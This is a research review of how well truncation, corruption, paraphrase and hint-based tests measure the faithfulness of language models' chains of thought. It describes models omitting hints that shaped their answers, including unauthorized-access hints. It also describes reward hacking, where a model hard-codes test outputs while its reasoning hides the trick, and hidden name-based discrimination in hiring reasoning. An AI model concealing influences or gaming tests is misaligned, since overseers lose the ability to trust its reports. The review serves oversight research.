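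The examples suggest that a gain on one test can carry over to others. Sun and colleagues read the Qwen2.5-7B chains with the largest gains on the text edits, which came from 27 questions. Fifteen of these questions had large gains on at least two tests, mostly because the chain now agreed better with the answer. In one, the model had to choose which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, it argued for dry brake pads but chose wet ones. After training, it argued that water acts as a bonding agent and again chose wet ones. The truncation score for this question rose from 0.19 to 0.92, and the filler score rose from 0.21 to 0.65.

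The new chain is at least consistent with the answer, which helps someone trying to find the error. It may even be faithful, if the false claim about water led to the choice. But the model made the same choice before it wrote anything about bonding, so it could also have invented the claim to fit that choice, and the higher scores don't show which happened.

In another example, about plant growth, the corruption score rose from 0.01 to 0.99. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a more concise chain. In the versions they print, though, the old chain's conclusion is that "the correct answer is the one that matches the given information", while the new chain's conclusion is option A. Stating the answer explicitly could raise the answer's probability after the intact chain even if the argument stayed the same.

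The parametric score doesn't start from this probability, because it counts changed answers after unlearning, so the 40 improvements in 48 cases are harder to explain this way. Another confound is possible, since a model that is close to choosing a different option will change its answer more easily whether someone edits its text or its weights. Gemma and Qwen score much higher on LogiQA, where they make more mistakes, than on OpenBookQA, on both the truncation and parametric tests. Llama's parametric score, however, is about the same on both benchmarks. Measuring the models' confidence and question-only accuracy before and after training would help settle this, but Sun and colleagues report neither.

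### Explanations with a known verdict

Checking whether a test measures faithfulness requires explanations whose faithfulness is known independently of the test. Zaman and Srivastava construct such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by giving models false beliefs.

For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is not, so a valid test should score the researcher explanation higher for that copy. They call the share of pairs of explanations that a test ranks correctly its causal diagnosticity, and compare it with a baseline of 0.50.

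They ran this on four tasks. Besides checking facts, the models completed analogies about cities and countries, counted the objects in a list that belong to a category, and answered questions that need several facts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it:

| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
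| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Corruption | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Only the paraphrase test is above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but its advantage is significant in five of them and its best result is 0.61. The filler test ranks 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen and 28% for Gemma.

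The design of the filler test may explain such reversals. The test replaces the explanation with dots, so the answer with dots is about the same whether the explanation was true or false. The ranking depends on how far each explanation moves the model from that answer. A false explanation could move it further because it conflicts with what the model believes. For truncation, Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a short explanation can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence, and that the score may partly reflect how unfamiliar text affects the model.

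The known verdicts are reliable only if the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false fact in the prompt without changing the weights. To check whether this worked, they measured how often the supposedly faithful explanation was the more likely one under the edited model. It nearly always was in fact checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, so the analogy results may rest on wrong labels. When they edited Qwen's weights instead, its fact-checking results fell to 0.48 for truncation and 0.46 for filler. The best results in those two rows therefore depend on how the false fact was introduced.

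Zaman and Srivastava also find that graded scores do far better than counts of changed answers. With counts, the filler test's 0.82 for Qwen falls to 0.008. Their formula gives credit only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a pair gets none if both explanations leave the answer unchanged. The low figure therefore shows that counting changed answers rarely separates the two explanations, not that it ranks the false one higher.

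These explanations are also short sentences that Zaman and Srivastava mostly generated to match the edits. Reasoning chains that a model writes while solving a problem may behave differently.

### Chains that experts have labelled

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains that Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written themselves, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts independently labelled each chain, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, one-sided explanations and conclusions that don't follow. They then discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve.

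Shen and colleagues then checked how well existing tests find the unfaithful chains. Their main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the test flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Truncation's F1 score for detecting unfaithful chains ranges from 10.7 to 63.2 out of 100 across the 16 pairings of model and subject. Truncation beats random guessing in 13 pairings and corruption in 15. This is better than in the experiments with false beliefs, but random guessing is easy to beat on F1. On the algebra questions, 22% of Llama's chains are unfaithful, so flagging every chain gives a precision of 0.22, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 36. Truncation scores 53 and corruption 67. For Qwen, flagging every chain scores 41, corruption 59 and truncation only 29. Corruption therefore detects unfaithful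 chains in algebra, where Shen and colleagues note that each step tends to depend on the last. It does less well where models can reach an answer without most of their steps.

Angdembay and colleagues used the same labels to examine a score based on removing steps. For a chain of T steps, it is

(1 / T) × Σ |p(a | full chain) − p(a | chain without step i)|

A randomly chosen faithful chain outscored a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 35% of the time, though a higher score should indicate a more faithful chain. A truncation measure, based on how much the answer probabilities change as each step appears, did little better at 37%.

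Accuracy can't fully explain this result. Among chains with correct answers, the figure for step removal was 33%, and among those with wrong answers it was 47%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The average scores show where the reversal comes from:

| Answer | Experts' label | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.371 |
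| Wrong | Unfaithful | 0.397 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that removing a step does little to a model that has solved the problem, because it can work out the step again, whereas a model that has built an argument around an answer it couldn't otherwise reach can't recover this way. If that is right, training that makes a model less able to recover from a missing step would raise its intervention sensitivity score without making its reasoning more faithful.

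They found the same reversal without human labels. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint with the correct answer, and kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score ranked chains from problems solved without a hint above these hinted chains in 39% of comparisons for Llama and 25% for Qwen. But they acknowledge that this comparison favours their explanation from the start, because the chains without hints all came from problems the model could solve unaided.

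The experts labeled the text without access to the model's internal computation, and they could probably see whether the answer was right. They could therefore have labeled a neat chain faithful even if it misrepresented the computation, and their high agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the FaithMATE experiments, makes the related point that the "ground truth" in such studies remains tied to particular tasks and constructions.

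Which test works best also depends on where the labels come from. Paraphrase was the most reliable test for models with false beliefs, but on the expert labels, corruption beat random guessing more often than paraphrase did. Anyone using one of these tests to evaluate a trained model would therefore need to validate it on the same kind of task and model, and preferably again after training.

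## Reasoning that determines the answer but omits what shaped it

Truncation, corruption, filler and paraphrase tests edit the chain of thought but not the prompt, so they can't detect when something in the prompt changed the chain without being mentioned in it. The imagined model that put a false perimeter of 32 into its chain was influenced in this way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by Zaman and Srivastava gives a real case.

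### A coin on a sea of mercury

A language model had to decide whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Its first chain of thought claimed that the coin would meet a lot of resistance and probably sink, and it answered no. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes. The new chain had three steps:

- Mercury has a very low viscosity, so it hardly resists flow.
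- The flowing mercury will probably pull the coin along.
- So the coin will be transported, and the answer is yes.

The chain of reasoning doesn't mention the professor. Its answer, "Yes", happens to be right because most coins float on mercury, but the chain doesn't mention floating. It relies instead on a current that isn't in the question.

Suppose we test this chain, and the professor's opinion alone isn't enough to make the model say yes. The model answers no if the tester cuts the chain before or after the first step, but yes if the cut comes after the second step. By the straight-line rule, the area over the truncation curve is (2 − ½) / 3 = 0.50, which is higher than the average Lanham and colleagues found on any benchmark. If the tester changes the second step to say that the mercury is still and the coin sinks, the model answers no again, so the chain passes the corruption test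 as well as the filler test.

All three results are correct, since the answer does depend on the steps. But the professor's sentence stays in the prompt in every test, so none of them can show its effect. To measure that, the tester has to delete the sentence, let the model write a new chain, and compare the answers.

A real chain of thought can strongly affect a model's answer while omitting a hint that also shaped it. Zaman and Srivastava looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer but the chain didn't mention it, and replaced the chain with dots. For Llama-3.2-3B on easy science questions, this changed the answer in 61 of 158 cases with a professor's hint and in 58 of 95 with a subtler visual one. For other models, the hint alone was enough to produce the answer. Gemma-3-4B kept its answer in all 83 cases on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions.

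### How often models mention hints they used

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mention a hint that influenced their answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata containing an answer, and checked that the models used them. Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

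Chen and colleagues then tested an idea close to the one behind training for sensitivity. They expected that a model trained to make more use of its chain would also mention more of what influenced it. They used reinforcement learning on hard maths and coding problems, with rewards for correct results, to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At first the mention rate rose, in relative terms, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on the harder science questions of GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training didn't raise it further. Given the size of the relative gains, both rates must have started below 20%, so the training had only a small effect in the expected direction.

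The results were worse in a second experiment, where the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learnt to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in more than half of the settings its chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

The model often wrote a false argument for the wrong option instead. In one chain that Chen and colleagues print, however, it settled on the correct option, then switched to the hinted one without explanation. Sensitivity tests might detect such a chain, because changing its argument would probably not change the answer. They could miss the false argument for the same reason they miss the professor in the mercury example. Chen and colleagues also warn that their questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain. On harder tasks, a model may not be able to keep an influence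 out of its reasoning.

### What newer models show

Reasoning models were already better than earlier models at acknowledging what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans marked the correct options in a series of example questions with a black square, then put a square next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. Three reasoning models acknowledged relying on the square in 17 to 35% of the cases where it had changed their answer, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model.

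The rates for later open models are mostly higher, but they vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of these models with six kinds of hint on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

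These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for professor hints two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point difference between two papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models differ.

A second analysis of the same experiment shows how much the definition can matter. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the model's thinking and the reply a user would see separately for words connected with each hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, 55.4% had such words only in the thinking, 32.4% in both places, and 11.8% in neither. For professor hints, only 2.4% had them in neither.

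So a word like "professor" nearly always appeared somewhere, but a language model judge found that only about half of the chains acknowledged the professor's influence. A model can name the professor, say it will work out the answer for itself, and then follow the professor anyway. Some other search words, such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", also turn up in ordinary reasoning. And the 10,506 cases may include mistakes the models would have made without a hint. For these reasons, the 11.8% probably understates how often a chain leaves out the hint's role. The results do show that a monitor should read the thinking as well as the reply. Young found no hint words in any of the 819 replies from GPT-OSS-120B, although 93% of its chains contained them.

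### Does leaving out the hint make a chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers have concluded too much from these results. In their own experiments on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains omitted a hint that had changed the answer. They consider these chains incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

Their first piece of evidence comes from sampling the same question many times. If n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and m of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

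faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. For hints in metadata or black squares, the small models' scores mostly stayed flat. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model reasons about the professor in every run and only sometimes has room to say so.

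But this score can never fall as k grows, whatever the model is doing. When Gemma wrote one chain per question, it mentioned the professor in about 17 to 20% of the switched answers. If every new chain had an independent 17% chance of a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 would be

1 − 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.95

A result near 0.9 is therefore what one would expect from a model that mentions the professor only now and then. The flat curves for the other hints can be explained by rates so close to zero that they stay close to zero after 16 attempts. A person who relies on an answer usually reads only the chain that came with it. Finding the professor in another chain shows that the model can mention him, but it doesn't make the first chain more informative.

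### Measuring the route through the chain

Their second argument is better. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate stage and the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the hint and the intermediate stage is the chain. Write q for the question without the hint and q′ for the question with it, c for the chain the model wrote without the hint and c′ for the one it wrote with it, and p for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

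direct effect = p(q′, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = p(q, c′) − p(q, c)

The first adds the hint but keeps the old chain. The second keeps the hint out of the prompt and swaps in the chain that the hint led to. With some invented probabilities of "yes" for the mercury question:

| | Chain written without the professor | Chain written with the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Professor not in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.85 |
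| Professor in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so most of the professor's influence would pass through a chain that never mentions him.

Zaman and Srivastava estimated both effects for chains that didn't mention the hint, with 95% confidence intervals from 10,000 resamplings of the data:

| Hint | Models | Result |
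|---|---|---|
| Professor | Three small models, three benchmarks | Indirect effect differs from zero in all nine pairings. Direct effect larger for Gemma-3-4B on two benchmarks, indirect effect larger for Llama-3-8B on two |
| Metadata | Same | Direct effect generally larger |
| Black squares | Same | Indirect effect generally larger |
| Professor | Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B | Indirect effect differs from zero for Llama on both benchmarks tested and for Qwen on one |
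| Metadata | Qwen3-32B | Indirect effect negative on both benchmarks |

They conclude that these chains are not purely post hoc, because the text itself affects the answer. They also find that the chain often works by making the other options less likely. In one example, a model had to say what a desert in Arizona with fossilized wood used to be. Without a hint, its chain considered forest, desert, glacier and grassland, but with a professor's hint for "forest", it considered only desert and forest.

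The chains that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer, though, which could raise the indirect effect by itself. Suppose the model picks "yes" because of the professor, writes three irrelevant sentences and ends with "the answer is yes". Moving this text into a prompt without the professor will still raise the probability of "yes". Zaman and Srivastava don't describe removing the answer line, so some of the indirect effect may be the copying that Garcia found in models of similar size.

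The result for Llama-3-8B needs care because the model often wrote an empty chain when the prompt contained a hint. In the filler test, only 24 of its 175 chains on OpenBookQA and 16 of 150 on StrategyQA were usable, and its indirect effect was larger on these two benchmarks. If the mediation analysis used only the usable chains, the comparison rests on very few examples. If it also included the empty ones, part of the effect came from removing the original reasoning.

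The negative results for Qwen3-32B mean that the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely than the original reasoning did. If these were again cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, it switched despite its reasoning, and the hint must have influenced the answer in some other way.

### Biased one sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues have evidence that is harder to explain as copying. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 40 MMLU problems on which a professor's wrong suggestion made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each problem, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They cut it after every sentence, and for each cut they moved the text before it into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish 100 times.

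The more of the hinted chain was moved into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. If the model had only been copying a final statement, the rate would have stayed low until that statement and then jumped. The hint seems instead to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, hinted chains contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. Each sentence was also plausible enough that the model didn't immediately reject it when the hint was gone.

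Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They chose problems on which the hint worked and picked the chains by hand, so the experiment can't show how common it is. But it does show that cases like the mercury example can happen in practice. Every step in such a chain can matter to the answer, and a truncation test would correctly show that the model's answer depends on its reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the chain had no effect on the answer. Their evidence also supports the sceptics, because it shows that a chain can pass a dependence test and still leave out a decisive influence. Most of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". The mercury chain may well be faithful in the sense that its written steps helped to produce the answer, but it gives the wrong reason for the model's change from no to yes.

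How much an omission matters depends on how the reasoning is used. A student can check a proof without knowing that a professor suggested the result, but an employer reviewing a hiring decision needs to know what shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name and email address. Sentences in its reasoning, such as one calling the applicant overqualified, pushed the decision towards no, but the names affected which points the model raised. Someone who read only the chain of thought would see a real cause of the rejection and miss the discrimination behind it.

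For the same reason, training could raise intervention sensitivity by moving a hint's influence from the direct route to the indirect one. The answer would then depend more on the text, but the text might be no more likely to mention the hint than before.

### Four ways to change the update

The best evidence that this often doesn't happen comes from training runs by Jia and colleagues. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To compute the update, the training program runs the finished responses through the model a second time. Jia and colleagues changed only this second pass.

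The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the second run, so the update can make a rewarded answer more likely only by using information in the reasoning chain's words or hidden states. CASE keeps a similar mask during testing, but Jia and colleagues remove theirs whenever the model generates text.

The gradient mask lets answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual but stops the training signal from passing back through those links, so the update can't directly strengthen the route from prompt to answer.

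CoT Gradient restricts which tokens may change the weights. In an ordinary update, the change to a layer's weight matrix W comes from a sum over all tokens in the prompt, chain and answer:

gradient for W = Σ xₜᵀ dₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, written as a row vector, and dₜ is how the loss would change with the layer's output at that token. CoT Gradient keeps only the terms for tokens in the chain. The loss on the answer still contributes to these terms because the answer attends to the chain, but training can reduce that loss only by changing how the model processes the chain.

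The last method, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), makes the prompt less reliable. It shifts the model's internal representation of the prompt by a small amount in the direction that does most harm:

shift = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to that representation)

ε sets the size of the shift. The update then trains the model to do well despite the shift, which should discourage answers that depend on some detail of the prompt. The chain also depends on the prompt, so FACT disturbs both routes and is less targeted than the masks.

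None of these methods rewards a model for mentioning a hint, so if mentions increase after training, that is much better evidence of more faithful reasoning than a higher score on a test that resembles the training.

| Method | Hinted arithmetic (1B model) | Code repair (4B and 12B models) | DAPO-Math (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Hint's value appears more often | Shortcut appears more often | Too costly to run |
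| Gradient mask | Hint's value appears more often | Little or no improvement | Too costly to run |
| CoT Gradient | Hint's value appears more often | Shortcut appears more often, most consistently | Hint stays visible |
| FACT | Hint's value appears more often | Shortcut appears more often | Not tried |

The table compares the chains with those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

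The first experiment used Gemma-3-1B and the hinted arithmetic problems mentioned earlier. The hint was a professor's guess that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but the guessed number rarely appeared in its reasoning chains. All four methods made the number appear much more often.

That measure only checks whether the chain contains the guessed number. If the professor guesses 42 and the model correctly works out 6 × 7 = 42, this counts as a mention. A chain that ends in the professor's wrong guess also counts, even if it presents the number as the result of a calculation, as in the triangle example. So the rise shows that the guessed number appears more often in the text, where a person can check it, but the text may not say where the number came from.

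To compare the influence of the prompt with that of the chain, Jia and colleagues flipped the guess's sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number in one place or the other. They combined the resulting shifts in the answer probabilities into an index:

(shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

If editing the chain gives a shift of 0.6 and editing the prompt gives a shift of 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A negative index means editing the prompt gives the larger shift. Under ordinary training, the index became increasingly negative. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed around zero or above. FACT also helped, but less consistently.

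So dependence on the chain and the visibility of the hint's value rose together. A model that just copied the number from its chain would also get a high index, but CoT Gradient did more than encourage copying. When the professor's guess was wrong, it produced clearly higher accuracy than ordinary training, so the model must sometimes have done the sum instead of using the guess.

### Code with the answers built in

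In the second experiment, Gemma-3-4B had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed some of the tests the program should pass, and the reward depended only on those. A model can cheat by writing a lookup table, a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. All the models learnt to do this. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but their accuracy on hidden tests stalled at about 32%.

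After ordinary training, the chains almost never revealed the lookup table. In one example, the task is to write a program that checks whether a small grid of symbols occurs inside a larger one. In its chain, the model repeats 11 times that some inputs are unhandled and proposes a sensible search through the larger grid. Its answer then hard-codes the results of all eight visible tests. The models trained with the update mask, CoT Gradient and FACT cheated in the same way, but they wrote the lookup table in the chain first. According to a language model judge, the chains revealed nearly every case of cheating after training with CoT Gradient. The overall pattern was the same for the 12-billion-parameter model.

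These chains show more of what the model is doing, but they don't describe it as a trick. The example calls the lookup table a "corrected version" of the program. A reader has to recognize the trick from the code, and could do so just as easily from the final answer, which contains the same table. The experiment matters mainly as a test of whether the reasoning matches the answer, and by that measure the improvement is large.

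With the gradient mask, chains here hid the lookup table about as often as after ordinary training. Jia and colleagues don't explain why the mask worked for arithmetic but not for code. Perhaps the model could already copy test results well enough through the open route from the tests to the answer, so blocking the signal that would strengthen that route made little difference. The mask also reduced the answer's direct dependence on the prompt less than the other three methods did. Its failure therefore fits the general pattern, in which the methods that reduced this dependence more also exposed the shortcut.

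The pattern doesn't hold for finer comparisons. The update mask and FACT had the highest necessity scores, based on how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the chain, but CoT Gradient exposed the lookup table most consistently. Ranking the three methods by necessity would therefore not have identified the best one for disclosure.

### Hints the model had never seen

In both of those experiments, the shortcut was available during training. In the third, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of maths problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training because the two masks need too much memory and computation at this scale.

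The models trained with and without CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about equally often, but their chains of thought differed when they followed a hint. Over the course of ordinary training, both explicit and implicit mentions of the hint became rarer. With CoT Gradient, implicit mentions rose to about 90% and explicit ones held steady. Weaker maths can't explain this gain, because the two models were equally accurate without hints.

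If "implicit" again means that the hinted value appears in the chain, the 90% figure has the same weakness as in the arithmetic experiment, and the explicit rate is more informative. CoT Gradient prevented the decline in that rate that ordinary training caused, but didn't raise it. This smaller achievement is still useful because training included no hints and didn't reward the model for disclosing them.

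## Checks that separate the explanations for a higher score

A truncation or corruption score can rise after training for several reasons, and other measurements can help tell them apart. A model that forgot its direct answers should do worse without a chain of thought. A model that copies the answer stated in its chain of thought should react mainly to changes in the answer line. A model that has become easier to disturb should also change its answer after harmless edits. Testers can check these predictions by running a few extra conditions on the model both before and after training.

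### Garcia's three controls

The first of three controls Garcia recommends for any corruption study is to compare accuracy with the chain and accuracy from the question alone, on the same questions. If the chain doesn't clearly help, he argues, nobody can interpret the effects of editing it. On his 60 problems without answer lines, Phi-3-mini solved 80% with the chain and 23% without it, a clear difference. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 18% with the chain and 8% without it, which could be chance (p = 0.18), so he treats the effects of editing its chains as descriptive only.

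He also asks testers to record where the chains state the answer, and to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. If the chains all end with an answer line, the tester repeats the whole procedure without that line. If a different part of the chain is then the most sensitive, the original result came from the answer line. Replacement sentences had side effects in his own experiments, so it is safer to delete the line than to replace it.

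If the higher score comes from copying, training should raise the score when the answer line is present and leave it about the same when the line is absent. For example, if the score goes from 30% to 60% with the line and from 10% to 12% without it, nearly all of the gain depends on the line.

The question-only control needs a stricter version, because a model that has forgotten its direct answers passes it by a wider margin than before. The tester can compare the model before and after training only on questions that it could not answer without a chain at either point. In the earlier invented example, forgetting doubled the share of answers that changed when the chain was deleted. But on the 30% of questions that the model never knew, that share was 75% both before and after training. Forgetting would not explain a rise that remained on such questions.

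To find these questions, the tester should ask each one several times with the options shuffled, which separates knowledge from lucky guesses. The tester should then collect new answers for scoring. If the tester reused the wrong answers from selection, every selected question would count as a change whenever the full chain led to the right answer.

### Matching confidence

Log-probability drops can grow just because a model has become more confident. To correct for this, a tester can divide the trained model's logits by a constant T, chosen so that its average confidence after unedited chains matches the old model's. The tester then divides the logits after edited chains by the same T and recomputes the drops.

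In the earlier two-option example, where training doubled the logits, setting T = 2 brings the drop back from 1.12 to 0.69, its value before training, so the whole gain came from confidence. A useful second measure is the number of times the intervention changes the most likely option.

This correction removes only a uniform change in confidence. If the model is more confident because its chains have become better, the correction can also remove part of a real improvement. A gain that shrinks after matching is therefore ambiguous, and harder to interpret than one that remains.

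### Harmless edits and new kinds of edit

For every harmful edit, a tester can make a harmless one at the same place, for example by rewording the step, writing "nine" for 9, or swapping two sums that don't depend on each other. These invented figures show why the comparison matters:

| Share of answers that change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| After an inserted error | 20% | 41% |
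| After a harmless edit to the same step | 5% | 24% |
| Difference | 15 points | 17 points |

The corruption score has doubled, but 19 of the 21 extra points also appear after harmless edits, so most of the rise comes from greater sensitivity to edits in general. If the model rewrites the later steps, the tester also needs a no-edit condition to measure chance variation.

A tester can check whether the model has only learnt to react to one kind of edit by using kinds that were absent from training. New questions with the same kind of edit aren't enough. After training on irrelevant facts, as in LIFT, the tester could use wrong sums, reversed comparisons and truncation. A gain on all of these would be evidence against a narrow learnt reaction, although forgetting could still raise the truncation score.

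A corruption score can also rise because the model corrects the inserted error less often. The tester can check this by reading a sample of continuations from before and after training and counting how many follow the error, correct it or become incoherent. If fewer continuations correct the error after training but the same number follow it, training has not made the model rely more on the altered step.

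### Crossing readers and chains

To separate changes in how a model writes chains from changes in how it reads them, a tester can save the chains that each version of the model wrote, edit them in the same way, and give both sets to both versions. In this invented example, the edits change the following shares of answers:

| Reader | Old chains | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20% | 22% |
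| Model after training | 41% | 43% |

An ordinary comparison uses only the 20% and the 43% and finds a rise of 23 points. The full table splits that rise into two effects:

effect of the reader = ½ × [(41 − 20) + (43 − 22)] = 21 points

effect of the chains = ½ × [(22 − 20) + (43 − 41)] = 2 points

Most of the rise comes from a change in how the model responds to reasoning, since the old chains would have produced nearly the same score with the trained model. This leaves little support for a claim that the model now writes more faithful reasoning. The trained model may use the steps more, or it may have forgotten answers or become fragile, so the tester still needs the other checks.

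If the four figures were instead 20%, 22%, 21% and 43%, only the new reader with the new chains would show a rise. One possible cause is a format, such as a particular kind of answer line, that training taught the model both to write and to react to.

After the edit, the tester can let the reader continue the chain or ask for the answer immediately. If the reader continues, its tendency to repair errors becomes part of the reader effect. Asking immediately avoids this but measures a different use of the chain. The tester also needs to score each of the four reader-writer combinations on unedited chains, because a model may have more trouble using another model's writing than its own.

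### Predicting the new answer

Most corruption scores count any change to the answer, even when the edit implies a specific new answer, such as the $22 in the problem about Janet's ducks.

Suppose two models each change their answer in 90% of such cases. The model that follows its steps gives the predicted answer 80% of the time, while the one that is merely disrupted gives it by chance 5% of the time. Both are equally likely to change their answer, so a change alone doesn't help us tell them apart, but the predicted answer is 16 times as likely to come from the model that follows its steps.

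When there are only two options, checking for the predicted answer has almost no advantage over checking for any change, because any change produces the predicted answer. A model can also copy the predicted answer if the edited chain states the new result, so the tester should edit an early step and remove everything after it.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, built a test that predicts what a model's answer should be after a tester edits its intermediate work. They chose tasks in which the model first writes an intermediate structure and a fixed rule computes the correct answer from it. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer marks each rubric item as true or false, and the rule adds up the points for the true items. If the items are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and the model marks only the first and last as true, the score is 4. If the tester changes the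 middle item to true, the score should become 6.

When the model's structure was correct, Somov and colleagues introduced a change, and when it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. The original question stayed in the prompt. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the answers matched the structure this often:

| Task | Structure | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times |
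|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | Database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of its variables | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last percentages and conclude that models don't reliably base their answers on the structure. That gap exaggerates the problem, because matching twice is harder than matching once even if the edit makes no difference. On chemistry grading, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched in 83% of cases before the edit and 83% after it, but it matched both times in only 70%. That counts as a gap of 13 points even though its match rate didn't fall.

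Comparing the match rates before and after the edit is fairer. The average match rate falls by about 15 points on factual claims and program output, falls slightly on chemistry grading, and rises on tables. Chemistry grading and program output are more informative because they allow many different answers, while for factual claims and tables the only predicted change is that the verdict flips.

The clearest failure was on the program task, where Qwen3-235B's match rate fell from 74% to 17% after the edit, while the smallest Qwen model's rate stayed at 26%. The larger model still sees the program and is probably good enough at the task to work out the output from it, so it may ignore the edited trace.

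Somov and colleagues also let some of the models pass the structure to an external tool that applies the rule. This reduced most gaps to below 3 points, and they conclude that much of the original problem came from applying the rule. But a model that calls the tool only has to copy the structure into the request, and the tool then forces the answer to depend on that structure. This is a good way to build a system whose answers follow an edited rubric, but it gives little evidence about how the model reasons without the tool.

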